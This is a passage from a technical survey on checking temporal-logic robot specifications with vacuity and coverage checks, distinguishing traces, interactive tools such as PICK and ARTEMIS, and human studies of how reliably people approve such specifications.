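| (¬r U r) ∧ F(r → X G ¬r) | X G ¬r | (¬r U r) ∧ F ¬r |

A correct formula such as r U G ¬r passes the test, because replacing its left side with "false" gives G ¬r, which is stricter than the original.

One requirement can also make another vacuous. Suppose one rule says the robot must eventually go inside whenever it is in the yard and it rains, G((yard ∧ rain) → F inside), and another keeps it out of the yard in the rain, G(rain → ¬yard). No system that obeys the second rule can trigger the first. A solver can detect this by checking whether the two rules together imply G ¬(yard ∧ rain). The author then has to decide whether the first rule is a deliberate backup or one of the two is wrong.

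### Finding behaviour that no formula constrains

A formula can be free of vacuity and still constrain very little of the system's behavior. Hoskote's Intel patent, *Property coverage in formal verification*, gives the example of a counter that must increase by one if it is below 5 and neither a stall nor a reset is in progress. The model checker explores every reachable state, but it tests the counter's value only in states immediately after one that meets those conditions, so this formula will not reveal a wrong value in any other state.

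*Coverage estimation for symbolic model checking* (Hoskote, Kam and colleagues, 1999) proposed a way to measure how complete a set of verified formulas is. The user picks a signal to observe, such as *dock*. A formula covers a state if changing the signal's value in that state alone makes the formula fail.

In this example, a model with four states, numbered 0 to 3, produces the trace {} {low} {dock} {}, with state 3 repeating forever. The model satisfies G(low → F dock) non-vacuously. The table shows the effect of flipping *dock* in each state.

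| State flipped | New trace | Does the formula still hold? | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | {dock} {low} {dock} {} | Yes | No |
| 1 | {} {low, dock} {dock} {} | Yes | No |
| 2 | {} {low} {} | No | Yes |
| 3 | {} {low} {dock} | Yes | No |

Coverage is one state in four, or 25%. The robot is away from its dock in all three uncovered states, but the formula never requires it to be away, so a robot that stayed at its dock all day would satisfy the formula.

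If the owner objects to that, the author can add a formula such as ¬dock W low, which keeps the robot away from its dock until its battery first runs low. This formula fails when *dock* is flipped in state 0, so it covers that state. A state counts as covered if any formula covers it, so adding this one brings coverage to 50%.

But 25% coverage is fine if the owner doesn't mind extra visits to the dock. Full coverage would mean that the formulas fix, in every state, whether the robot is docked, which is usually more than anyone wants. The list of uncovered states is therefore more useful than the percentage. Hoskote's software can also print the shortest trace to an uncovered state, so the engineer can see how the system gets there.

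### Different ways to change the model

Flipping a value in one state at a time can leave the states that satisfy an "eventually" property uncovered. Suppose the robot stays at its dock for two steps after its battery runs low. Flipping *dock* in either state leaves *dock* true in the other, so F dock stays true and neither state is covered. The algorithm in Hoskote's patent avoids this by counting the first state in which the awaited event occurs as covered.

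Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi, in *Coverage Metrics for Temporal Logic Model Checking*, criticize this algorithm because its result depends on a formula's syntax, so two equivalent formulas can cover different states. Under the algorithm's rules, even the tautology dock → dock covers every state where the robot is docked, although no change to the model could make the formula fail. The algorithm also accepts only a subset of CTL without disjunctions.

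They argue that a coverage metric should separate the system from its environment. The robot controls whether it docks, but not its battery reading. Asking whether a formula covers *low* makes little sense, because the system has to cope with every value the environment might produce.

They also distinguish between changing a signal in one state and holding it at one value in every state. If an engineer can hold a control signal permanently on without violating any formula, the signal serves no purpose under the specification. Either a requirement is missing or the circuit contains an unnecessary part.

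*Coverage Metrics for Formal Verification* also considers changes that delete part of the design, such as a line of code. An LTL formula has to hold on every trace, so removing traces this way can never make it fail. Chockler and colleagues instead check whether the formula has become vacuous. If an engineer deletes the part of the robot's program in which the battery runs low, G(low → F dock) still holds, but only vacuously, which shows that the formula depends on the deleted part.

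They call this vacuity coverage and the original kind falsity coverage. A state can have one without the other. In the four-state model, flipping *dock* in state 3 leaves the robot at its dock forever. The formula still holds, so state 3 has no falsity coverage. But G F dock now holds too, so the formula is true regardless of the battery, and state 3 has vacuity coverage. States 0 and 1 have neither.

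| Change to the model | What counts as coverage | What a gap can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Flip a signal in one state | A formula fails | A state in which no formula checks the signal |
| Fix a control signal on or off everywhere | A formula fails | A signal that no formula needs |
| Delete a state, path or line of code | A formula becomes vacuous | Behaviour that no formula refers to |

### False alarms and cost

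Later work contradicts the IBM team's experience that vacuous passes always indicate a problem. *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, cites published studies in which engineers did not regard every vacuity as a problem. It also warns that some definitions of vacuity need computationally intensive algorithms, so a user may wait a long time for uninteresting results.

If the robot's delivery route passes through its dock every hour, the model satisfies G F dock, and the check reports that the battery made no difference, even though nothing is wrong with the robot or the formula. The IBM team's restricted class of formulas may have produced fewer such reports than later methods that examine every part of a formula. Ben-David and colleagues focus on triggers that never occur, which they call temporal antecedent failure.

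Even that kind of report can be harmless. A rule that the robot must shut down if it overheats is vacuous in a model where it never overheats, but the owner would still want the rule. An engineer therefore has to decide whether each report points to a real problem.

If no proposition is repeated in a formula, the basic vacuity check needs at most one extra run of the model checker per proposition. Measuring coverage takes longer if the tool runs the model checker once for every state, altering that state each time. Chockler and colleagues save time by sharing work between the altered models, since each differs from the original in only one state. For CTL, this reduces the average time from quadratic in the size of the model to roughly its size times the logarithm of its size.

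The method by Hoskote and colleagues has the same order of complexity as model checking. In practice it can take somewhat longer than verification, because it may have to compute every reachable state even if verification did not.

Industrial tools adopted simple versions of these checks early. Chockler and colleagues describe FormalCheck, a verification tool that looked for triggers that never occurred and replaced constraints with "false" to see whether they mattered. In hardware engineering, *How to Avoid the Pitfalls of Mixing Formal and Simulation Coverage* describes changing the design model to measure whether assertions, the formulas attached to a circuit, can detect errors. It contrasts this with code coverage, which measures how much of a design's code ran during a test, even if no assertion checked what that code did.

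Both checks could also screen formulas written by a language model. In the test by Newcomb and Ochoa, for example, a typical formula for the manual override rule did not forbid override under the two exceptions. If an engineer took a correct design and switched the override permission on in a state where it should be off, the formula would still hold, and a coverage check would list that state.

### Which authoring errors the checks expose

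The table applies both checks to errors from earlier sections. In each case, the design does what the author wanted, the formula is wrong, and the verifier reports success. The missing G and deadline examples use the four-state model above.

| Error | Wrong formula | Vacuity check | Coverage check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing G | low → F dock | Exposes it: the stricter formula ¬low also holds | Exposes it: no state is covered |
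| Belief that U switches its left side off | charge U full | Misses it | Exposes it: charging could continue after the battery is full |
| F used for the first occurrence | F(r ∧ X G ¬r) | Misses it | Exposes it: red could come on earlier as well |
| U used where W was meant | charge U full | Misses it if the battery always fills in the model | Misses it for the same reason |
| Deadline too strict | G(low → X dock) | Misses it | Misses it |

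The vacuity check catches the missing G, the most common writing error. Without G, the specification constrains only runs that start with a low battery, and the robot never starts with one. The check also reports that F dock holds whatever the battery does, because the robot docks in every run. It would report nothing only if some runs of the model started with a low battery and others never reached the dock.

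Coverage also exposes the error that the most experts made, which was in the formula for a red light that is on in exactly one state. Suppose a correct design produces {} {} {r} {}. Flipping r in any one state makes the right formula, ¬r U (r ∧ X G ¬r), false, so that formula covers all four states. The wrong formula, F(r ∧ X G ¬r), covers only the last two. It still accepts the trace after r is flipped in state 0, which gives {r} {} {r} {}, where red is on twice. An author who sees this trace has a good chance of noticing the mistake.

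Both checks mainly find formulas that are too weak. A formula that is too strict usually fails verification, but it can pass if the design is also stricter than necessary. In the four-state model, the robot docks one step after its battery runs low, so it satisfies G(low → X dock) even though nobody intended a one-step deadline. That formula covers exactly the same state as the correct one.

The coverage check can also miss faults when the design behaves wrongly. Suppose a language model reads a faulty controller and copies the fault into the formula. Correcting the controller in one state may then make the formula fail, so the check counts the faulty state as covered. The check also misses behaviour that the programmer forgot, because it can flip signals only in states that the model of the design contains. If neither the programmer nor the formula's author thought about a broken charger,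 the check will not report a state for it as uncovered.

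## Checking a formula against traces, diagrams and paraphrases

A coverage check can produce the trace {r} {} {r} {}, in which a red light comes on twice, but only a person can decide whether that run is acceptable. An author can also view the formula as a diagram or an English paraphrase, each of which requires a different judgment.

| Aid | What the person sees | What they have to decide | Main weakness |
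|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | One run | Is this run acceptable? | Other runs may still be wrong |
| Diagram | A picture that stands for many runs | Does it allow every run I want and no others? | The reader must know what the drawing conventions mean |
| Paraphrase | An English sentence | Is this what I want? | The sentence may have two readings |

People can judge a trace this way without knowing temporal logic, because they compare it with the behavior they want. In the LTL surveys, participants instead had to decide whether a trace satisfied a formula.

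### Simulators and steppers

A simulator shows runs that satisfy a specification, which can expose a formula that is too weak but not one that is too strict. An author who wrote G(low → X dock) would see a robot that always docks one step after a low reading, and nothing would look wrong. The mistake shows only in a run that the formula rejects, such as {low} {} {dock} {}, so the author should also ask for rejected runs.

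A stepper shows which parts of a formula are true in each state. Suppose the author meant G(low → F dock) but forgot the G. On the trace {} {low}, the stepper would show that the implication is true in state 0 and false in state 1, but that the whole formula is satisfied. The author can then see that the formula requires the implication to hold only in state 0. The LTL Tutor uses a stepper to explain wrong answers. But a stepper helps only if the trace exposes the error. On {low} {dock} {}, the implication is true in every state, so the formula is satisfied with or without the G.

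### Timelines, automata and graphical editors

A timeline with one row per proposition contains the same information as a trace. Graphical editors let one timeline stand for a whole class of runs. *ViSpec* (Hoxha, Mavridis and Fainekos, 2015) describes such an editor for metric temporal logic, which attaches time intervals to LTL's operators. The user picks an operator such as "always" or "eventually always", fills in the times in an English sentence, and chooses a curve that fits. The curve is only an example, so for "engine speed stays below 4000 for 36 seconds", any curve below the 4000 line would do.

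Users combine requirements by arranging these blocks on the screen, and the arrangement can mislead. A block placed below another means "if the upper one holds, so must the lower one". Hoxha and colleagues write that this defines an order of events, but their example formula doesn't:

F[0,40](speed > 100) → F[0,30](rpm > 3000).

Both intervals start at time 0. If the car first exceeds 100 at second 35, the engine must have exceeded 3000 at least five seconds earlier. The user has to indent the lower block to make its interval start when the car exceeds 100.

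Hoxha and colleagues report that students and people from industry defined requirements with high accuracy in the ViSpec editor. Nobody in the study wrote formulas for comparison. The team assumed from informal experience that non-experts would fail to write them, and left testing experts for later. The study therefore supports the claim that people can use the editor, but doesn't show whether they make fewer mistakes with it than when they write formulas.

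An automaton diagram covers every run, but a small detail can change its meaning. The diagram for low U dock needs a waiting state and a finished state. The run stays in the waiting state while the battery is low and moves to the finished state when the robot docks. The diagram for low W dock can have the same states and arrows, differing only in a mark on the waiting state, which means that a run may stay there forever. Someone who confuses U with W in a formula could easily overlook that mark.

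### Paraphrases that repeat the ambiguity

A paraphrase is useful when it spells out what the formula leaves open. A literal paraphrase, which replaces each operator with an English word, often repeats the word that misled the author.

| Formula | Literal paraphrase | More explicit paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| low → F dock | If the battery is low, the robot eventually docks. | If the battery is low at the very start, the robot docks then or later. Later low readings don't matter. |
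| charge U full | The robot charges until its battery is full. | The battery will be full at some point, and the robot charges in every state before that. From then on, it may charge or not. |
| F(r ∧ X G ¬r) | At some point red is on, and after that it stays off. | Red is on at least once, and there is a last time. It may be on any number of times before that. |

Each literal paraphrase sounds like the requirement the author probably had in mind, so the author approves it. A simple test for a paraphrasing tool is to give it both charge U full and charge W full. If it returns the same sentence for both, it can't help the author choose between U and W.

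The phrase-by-phrase pairs in *nl2spec* (2023) make it easier to find a mistranslated phrase. But if the English never says "always", no phrase corresponds to a missing G, so a user who checks only the pairs may not notice the omission. The user also has to read some logic, and Mendoza and colleagues argue that checking a formula directly can be as hard as writing it.

### Traces that separate two formulas

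If the author has two candidate formulas, A and B, a solver can search for a trace that satisfies only one of them by checking A ∧ ¬B and B ∧ ¬A for satisfiability. If no such trace exists, the formulas are equivalent and the author can keep whichever is easier to read.

Take these two versions of the robot's requirement:

- A: G(low → F dock)
- B: G(low → X dock)

The trace {low} {} {dock} {} satisfies A because the robot docks two steps after the low reading, but it violates B because the robot isn't at the dock one step after the reading. The solver finds no trace that satisfies B but violates A, because B implies A. The owner therefore only has to decide whether a two-step delay is acceptable, which rules out B if it is and A if it isn't.

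The outcome can depend on which trace the solver returns, though. The trace {low, dock} {} also separates the two formulas, because it satisfies A (F includes the present) and violates B. But it shows a robot leaving its dock with a low battery, and an owner who rejects it for that reason rules out A without objecting to a delay. If the same owner accepts {low} {} {dock} {}, B is ruled out too, and the author learns that the requirement needs a clause about charging.

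### Fifteen questions or four

With more candidates, the number of questions depends on how the tool chooses its traces. If it compares two candidates at a time, each answer is guaranteed to remove only one, so *n* candidates may take *n* − 1 questions. If every answer removes half of the remaining candidates, about log₂ *n* questions are enough. For 16 candidates, the first method may take 15 questions, while the second takes four.

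Suppose the 16 candidates give the robot deadlines of 1 to 16 steps to reach its dock after a low reading. A pairwise tool might start by comparing deadlines 1 and 2, showing a run in which the robot docks after two steps. If the owner accepts that run, only the one-step deadline is ruled out. A balanced tool would show a run in which the robot docks after nine steps, which satisfies eight candidates and violates the other eight. Either answer leaves eight candidates, and the next three answers reduce them to four, two and then one.

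The tool can't always halve the number of candidates. If the candidates instead required the robot to arrive after exactly 1 step, exactly 2 steps, and so on up to 16, a run with one low reading and one visit could satisfy at most one of them. The owner might then have to reject 15 such runs, whatever order the tool showed them in.

### How PICK counts votes

PICK requires more than one answer before it removes a candidate formula, so a single mistake by the user doesn't discard the right one. *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool. A language model or another source supplies several candidates, about four by default. PICK then shows two traces at a time, because people notice differences more easily side by side, and the user accepts or rejects each trace.

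Every answer counts for or against all the candidates:

- If the user accepts a trace, candidates that accept it get an upvote and the others get a downvote.
- If the user rejects a trace, candidates that accept it get a downvote. The others get nothing, so that no candidate wins merely because the user rejected its rivals.
- "Unsure" changes no votes.

In PICK, two downvotes eliminate a candidate, and the winner needs at least one upvote. Here is how these rules would apply to the two formulas above and a third candidate, C, which is low → F dock, without the G. The scores are each candidate's upvotes and downvotes so far.

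| Trace | Owner's answer | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {low} {} {dock} {} | Accept | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| {} {low} | Reject | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| {low} {} {} {dock} {} | Accept | 2 / 0 | 0 / 2, out | 2 / 1 |
| {dock} {low} | Reject | 2 / 0 | 0 / 2 | 2 / 2, out |

A is left. If the owner later changes an answer, PICK recalculates the scores and may bring a candidate back.

Prasad and colleagues chose the threshold of two downvotes after pilot tests in which one downvote eliminated a candidate and many participants eliminated every candidate. PICK lowers the threshold when only one trace separates two candidates, since one trace can't give a candidate two downvotes.

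### The LTL study

For their LTL study, Prasad and colleagues recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. All knew Boolean logic and had some programming experience but, according to Prasad and colleagues, essentially no knowledge of LTL. After a short tutorial with practice traces, the recruits classified traces for three requirements from the LTL surveys without ever seeing a formula. The candidate formulas were ones that survey participants had written, including the correct one.

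| Group | Task | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50 people using PICK | Classify traces | 84 of 150 (56%) |
| Participants in the first LTL study | Write the formula | 104 of 240 (43%) |
| Participants in the second LTL study | Write the formula | 59 of 134 (44%) |

The advantage came mainly from the requirement "red is on in exactly one state", where the PICK group clearly beat both earlier groups. More experts had made mistakes on this requirement than on any other, but a second red state is easy to see in a trace. The differences on the other two requirements were not statistically significant.

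The comparison favours PICK because its users only had to arrive at one of a few candidate formulas, which always included the correct one, while the earlier participants had to write the formula themselves. One requirement had only three candidates, so a random choice would have been right a third of the time. The study shows that people who can't write LTL can often recognise what they want, but not how trained authors would do if they chose from the same list.

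Prasad and colleagues ran that comparison for two other notations, regular expressions (patterns that match text) and access-control policies. A control group of 50 chose directly from the list, while two PICK groups of 50 classified examples, one of them with the list in view. Both PICK groups scored higher than the control group on all seven problems, and at least one group's lead was statistically significant on five. On one regular-expression problem, accuracy was 22% in the control group, 60% in the PICK group that saw the list and 72% in the PICK group that didn't. The two PICK groups did not differ significantly on any problem.

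In the LTL study, 44% of the results were still wrong. Some participants may have read the English differently. For example, one requirement is that red is on "for zero or more states" and then turns off for good. A trace in which red is never on satisfies this requirement, but someone who thinks a light can only turn off after being on would reject that trace.

PICK also needed more answers than halving would:

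| Requirement | Candidates | Median traces classified by people who got it right | Median for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red is on in exactly one state | 9 | 14 | 13 |
| Red is on for zero or more states, then off for good | 7 | 16 | 10 |
| Whenever red is on, blue is on then or later | 3 | 8 | 8 |

If each question eliminated half of the remaining candidates, four questions would be enough to reduce nine candidates to one. PICK took more questions, partly because of its two-downvote rule and partly because a winner in the study needed four upvotes.

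### LTLTalk and demonstrations

*Interactive Synthesis of Temporal Specifications from Examples and Natural Language* (Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar, 2020) presents LTLTalk, an earlier tool built for a simulated robot that moves over wet and dry tiles and picks up coloured objects. The user describes a task and demonstrates it once. Most tasks then took fewer than four further questions and less than 20 seconds.

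In the LTLTalk example, the user asks the robot to take one red item from a certain tile. LTLTalk finds four formulas that fit the demonstration: take one red item, take one item of any colour, take every red item, or cross a wet tile before taking every red item. It then generates a scene in which the tile holds only a green triangle and the robot takes it. The user rejects this, which rules out "any colour". In the next scene, the robot stays on dry tiles and takes one of two red items. The user accepts this, which leaves only "take one red item".

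LTLTalk generates negative examples on the assumption that the user did nothing unnecessary. If the user picked up three items, picking up only two becomes a negative example. The user therefore doesn't have to demonstrate failures, but a careless demonstration can produce incorrect negative examples.

*Interactive Learning from Natural Language and Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (2022) adds direct questions, such as how many seconds the robot has to complete a task. In its experiments, a simple program with access to the intended formula answered them.

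### Simulated answers in ARTEMIS and active learning

ARTEMIS, the tool by Mendoza and colleagues that translates requirements through structured English, splits a requirement into parts and chooses traces that divide the candidate formulas as evenly as possible. In one aviation requirement, exceeding sensor limits "shall latch an autopilot pullup" under certain conditions, such as the pilot not being in control. The quoted phrase alone had nine candidates. ARTEMIS separated them in three questions, using traces that contained only the pullup signal, whereas comparing candidates in pairs could have taken eight questions.

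ARTEMIS was 1.57 times as accurate as the best competing method when using Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 1.43 times as accurate when using GPT-4.1. A requirement counted as correct if at least one of ten candidates matched a reading that experts considered plausible, so a user would still have to find the matching candidate.

The other figure, up to 10.83 times less validation effort than LTLTalk's pairwise method, is the largest saving on any single requirement. On average, ARTEMIS needed 1.74 times fewer traces, or 2.52 times fewer when there were more than ten candidates. The longest session shrank from 93 traces to 11.

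Software, not real users, accepted or rejected each of these traces according to a formula that an expert had approved. The experiment therefore measured how many questions a person who never makes a mistake would have to answer, not how long people take or how often they are wrong. It also left out the work of checking that ARTEMIS had split the English correctly, which Mendoza and colleagues consider negligible.

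The tool in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) generates every LTLf formula up to a chosen size, instead of taking candidates from a language model, and discards those that contradict the user's answers. It compares its current best guess with another formula and asks the user whether to accept a trace that satisfies only one of them. For example, a user who wants a delivery after each pickup, with no other pickup in between, would reject {pickup} {pickup} {deliver}, which rules out formulas that allow two pickups in a row.

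Across 20 target formulas with unrestricted traces, the tool needed 16.2 labelled traces on average, including ten random traces to start. For the largest formulas, it generated up to 5.1 million candidates but needed only 20.9 traces on average. For another 16 targets in simulated environments, such as a taxi world, the average was 12.5. The tool found a formula equivalent to the target every time, provided it continued until no other candidate could be distinguished from its guess.

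When the tool, using its default order, stopped after comparing its guess with only three rivals, it succeeded in 40 of 80 runs in the environments. Random tests rarely revealed these failures. Again, a program that knew the target gave all the answers, and Roy and Huang leave tests with people and with mistaken labels to future work.

### Test cases written by a language model

An author can also collect examples before writing the formula. For the delivery robot, the formula should accept the run {low} {} {dock} {} and reject the run {} {low}.

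*Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (Cunha and Macedo, 2025) tested whether GPT-5 could write test cases for specifications. The study used 43 requirements about the structure of data in Alloy, such as "Only students can be enrolled in courses", so the results don't directly apply to temporal logic. When the prompt contained worked examples, 247 of 258 test cases (96%) were valid.

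They then ran the test cases on thousands of wrong specifications that students had written. With one example to accept and one to reject per requirement, the tests missed 38% of the wrong specifications on average, compared with 6% with five of each. These figures cover only requirements for which every test was valid, and someone writing a specification without the right answer couldn't know whether their tests were all valid.

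The invalid tests were often for requirements that confuse people too. In "A professor cannot teach colleagues", "colleagues" was meant to refer to professors who teach a course together, but GPT-5 took it to mean all other professors, as many students had. If a model writes both the formula and the tests, it may misread a requirement the same way both times, and the wrong formula will pass every test. A person should therefore approve the tests, at least for requirements with more than one reading.

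### When people mislabel examples

Most of these methods assume that the answers are right. If a person judges each trace correctly 90% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that every answer is correct is 66% for four traces and 21% for 15. Balanced splitting therefore reduces the risk of error as well as the work, but one wrong answer can still remove the right formula.

PICK tolerates one mistake but requires more answers. At the same error rate, someone who classifies 14 traces has only a 58% chance of making at most one mistake. PICK lists earlier answers so that users can spot and correct errors, though participants in the studies rarely did. An owner checking a real robot may be more careful than a participant paid about five dollars for half an hour.

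A tool can also ask multiple-choice questions. Socrates, presented in *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026), describes a situation and asks the user to choose among several outcomes. Users answered these questions 38% more accurately than questions that required them to label examples. However, the tasks involved editing images and transforming tables, where labelling can mean marking every face in a crowded photo. Accepting or rejecting a short trace is much simpler, so the gain for LTL might be smaller. Multiple-choice questions also describe situations in English, so users would again have to interpret words like "until".

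### When the right formula is missing

A tool that chooses between candidate formulas can't return the correct one if it isn't among them. In the ARTEMIS experiments, the language model failed to produce a plausible formula for 14% of requirements even after 1,000 attempts. Mendoza and colleagues added expert formulas to the candidate lists before they counted traces, so their figures for validation effort don't reflect these failures.

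PICK can end with no candidates left, which is a sign that something is wrong. Prasad and colleagues tested this with a date pattern for which every candidate was wrong. About two-thirds of PICK users eliminated them all, while only 26% of the control group gave the right answer. But PICK users may also eliminate every candidate by mistake. In the policy study, they did so two to four times as often as the control group, even though a correct policy was available. When no candidates are left, the user can reword the request, and PICK applies the earlier answers to the new candidates.

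An error that all the candidates share is harder to notice. If every candidate lets the robot leave its dock without charging, they agree about such runs, so there is no disagreement for the tool to show the author. An author can reduce this risk by getting candidates from several models or adding versions with known misconceptions. Prasad and colleagues also suggest checking the last remaining candidate against more traces, both ones it accepts and ones it rejects.

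An incorrect hint from the user can also remove the right formula. In Roy and Huang's experiments, correct hints about the requirement reduced the number of questions by up to 16%. When the tool used an incorrect hint to exclude formulas, its success rate fell from 100% to between 54% and 74%. Using the same kind of hint only to decide which formulas to compare first did not cause this drop.

### Long traces and impossible ones

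Checking a complicated formula doesn't always require a long trace. Prasad and colleagues found that two or three states were enough to distinguish candidate formulas like those in their study. ARTEMIS's traces averaged 3.1 states and 3.3 variables, but the longest had 19 states. Splitting a requirement into parts reduced the number of variables by a factor of 1.4 on average. But the user then judges each part separately, and may approve every part while misunderstanding how they work together.

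A trace can also be hard to judge because it could never happen. A solver given only the formulas might produce a trace in which a robot delivers a parcel it never picked up. The requirement allows this trace, but the owner might reject it as impossible, and the tool would then discard the right formula. Roy and Huang avoid the problem by giving the tool a model of the environment and showing only traces that the model permits. In their taxi example, a passenger can't arrive without being picked up, so "eventually arrive" and "pick up, then arrive" accept the same possible traces, and the user doesn't have to choose between them.

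## Asking people to approve a robot's specification

After the checks, the author asks the people who will own the robot or work beside it to approve its specification. Their approval is good evidence that the specification is right only if they would have rejected a wrong one.

Researchers often argue that temporal logic makes a robot's behaviour interpretable, because every symbol in a formula has a fixed meaning and someone can always translate the formula into English. Neither is true of the numbers inside a neural network. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) looked for evidence behind this claim in papers from 2012 to 2022. Of the 25 papers that made the claim, three cited social science research in support, and none tested it on anyone but their own authors.

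The claim that temporal logic is easy to interpret is still common. Roy and Huang call it "compact and interpretable", although their tool asks users only to label traces and answer questions in plain language. *Guided by Stars* (2025) assesses the interpretability of learned formulas with readability statistics rather than by testing human readers. Software now also produces robot specifications by translating English or learning from examples, as *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) describes, so the person who approves such a formula may be the first to read it.

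### The capture-the-flag experiment

Siu and colleagues tested the claim on 62 adults from the general public and formal methods research groups. Each case showed a map of a grid world and a set of STL constraints on the blue team's moves. To win, blue had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding the red players, who never moved. Participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the constraints would win.

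A smaller case shows why this is hard. Suppose a robot moves along a single row, at most one column per step. It starts in column 5 and its goal is column 8. A red player in column 1 catches it if it comes within one column. With *x* for the robot's column, the specification is

G[0,10](x > 3) ∧ F[0,30](x = 8).

The specification is invalid because the robot can satisfy the formula and still lose the game. The first constraint lapses after step 10, so the robot can wait until then, walk left into the red player's reach at step 13, and still get to column 8 by step 19. A reviewer who thinks only of the direct route, which reaches the goal at step 3 and wins, will approve the specification.

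Participants could answer that a specification was valid, invalid because no plan could satisfy it, or invalid because some plan that satisfied it would lose. After a tutorial and practice questions with feedback, each person judged 30 cases and earned money for every correct answer. The mean score was 13.6 out of 30, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

Someone who chose among the three answers at random would score 33%. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who approved all of them without reading them would score 50% on average, which is higher than the participants' score.

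| Factor | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Format: raw formula, indented English text or decision tree | No significant effect, though participants tended to prefer the English |
| Length and nesting of the specification | No significant effect |
| Familiarity with formal methods | Higher accuracy, but a weak correlation (0.28) |
| Level of education | Significant in the main analysis, but not in a follow-up correlation |
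| Whether the specification was valid | Much higher accuracy on valid specifications |

People did no better with the English version, which spelled out every operator. This suggests that unfamiliar symbols were not the main difficulty. The result for length is a reason to doubt that readability statistics can replace tests with people, although all of the specifications were fairly short, at 17 to 49 symbols.

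### A bias towards approval

Participants were right more often than wrong about valid specifications, but the reverse was true when a specification allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias and suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Accepting a faulty specification is more dangerous than rejecting a valid one, because the review is meant to catch faults.

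However, the scoring may exaggerate the bias. Participants had one option for approving a specification and two for rejecting it, and a rejection for the wrong reason counted as an error. Someone who correctly judged 65% of the valid specifications and 65% of the invalid ones, but guessed the reason for each rejection, would score 65% on the valid specifications and only about a third on the invalid ones.

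Siu and colleagues also found signs of the bias in the first LTL survey, where participants judged single traces and did worse on traces that violated the formula. Mistaking U for W, the most common error in that task, may partly explain this because it usually leads people to accept a trace they should reject.

Participants were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful in practice. The 13 who knew formal methods well were highly confident whether they were right or wrong, so an owner could not rely on an expert's confidence either.

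### Drawing runs before answering

If people approve too quickly, a natural remedy is to make them work through examples first. *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 55 people and a similar game. The robot had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one space of a red player. Each person judged ten specifications as valid or invalid, so random guessing would score 50%.

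A control group only had to answer "valid" or "invalid". Two other groups practised active learning by drawing example runs first. They had to draw three runs that satisfied the specification and won before answering "valid", or one that satisfied it and lost before answering "invalid". For one of these groups, software checked each run against the specification and rejected those that violated it.

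| Group | People | Gave up | Average time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 17 | 4 | 20 minutes | 62% |
| Drew runs, no feedback | 18 | 3 | 36 minutes | 66% |
| Drew runs, with feedback | 16 | 1 | 40 minutes | 67% |

Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Every group did better than guessing, but accuracy did not differ significantly between groups, even though drawing runs roughly doubled the time. The times and accuracies exclude the eight people who gave up. Four others thought aloud in a separate group.

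The study was too small to rule out a useful benefit from drawing runs with feedback. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the effect on accuracy could be anywhere from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 16. The study also had only one session, and the benefits of active learning often take a semester to appear.

Part of the explanation is that three winning runs are only weak evidence that a specification is valid, although one losing run is enough to prove it invalid. In the corridor example, a reviewer could draw robots that wait zero, one and two steps before heading to the goal. All three runs satisfy the formula and win, so none of them reveals the fault.

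Something similar seems to have happened in the experiment. In the group without feedback, 34% of the runs violated the specification. But when the specification was invalid, participants who wrongly answered "valid" were more likely to have drawn runs that satisfied it than those who answered correctly. The participants who drew permitted runs but answered wrongly had understood the constraints well enough to draw those runs, but had not found a permitted run that lost. Some of those who correctly answered "invalid" had based their answer on a losing run that the specification forbade.

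Hurley and colleagues did not find that accuracy depended on whether a specification was valid, so they did not reproduce the approval bias. They did reproduce the finding that people were about as confident when wrong as when right. Participants with more experience in science and engineering were more confident, even when they were wrong.

One participant imagined the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught, then checked whether the constraints would stop it. This is better than looking for a winning run, because it starts from the outcome the specification has to prevent.

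### Querying an agent with ASQ-IT

Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025), in *ASQ-IT*, report much better results from people without training in logic. ASQ-IT shows clips of a trained AI agent driving on a simulated highway. The user chooses from menus how a clip should start, how it should end and what should happen in between. Software turns these choices into an LTLf formula and searches a library of recorded runs. For clips that start in lane 1 behind another car, end in lane 4, and show the agent not behind a car at some point, the formula is

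(lane1 ∧ behind) ∧ F ¬behind ∧ F G lane4.

Since the traces are finite, F G lane4 requires only that the clip end in lane 4.

In the first study, 40 people recruited online had about ten minutes of training and then matched queries with clips and descriptions. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%. Participants did better than that on all six questions and were about 90% accurate on four. Nearly all of the errors came from confusing being behind a car with being in front of one, or from ignoring the constraint on the middle of the clip, the part of the query that describes change over time.

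In the second study, 13 graduate students tried to find what triggered a fault. The agent drove normally until it was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen, after which it tried to hit other cars. Four of the eight students who used ASQ-IT identified the exact trigger, compared with one of the five who watched a fixed selection of clips. These groups are too small to show that ASQ-IT made people more accurate, but it did let them test their ideas about the trigger. One student suspected the correct trigger and asked for clips of the agent above another car in other lanes, to see whether the lane mattered.

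These results don't contradict the STL experiments, because the tasks are so different.

| | Approving an STL specification | Querying with ASQ-IT |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A complete set of constraints that someone else wrote | A narrow question of the user's own |
| Who finds the runs | The reviewer, by imagining or drawing them | Software |
| What the person decides | Whether every permitted run is acceptable | What the agent does in a few clips |
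| What one good run establishes | Almost nothing | That the agent can behave this way |

ASQ-IT users see what the agent did in recorded runs, not everything that a specification allows. Even if a search finds no clip of a collision, the agent may still collide in a situation that wasn't recorded. Someone using ASQ-IT to approve a robot would also have to think of the right query, much as the reviewer of an STL specification has to think of the right run.

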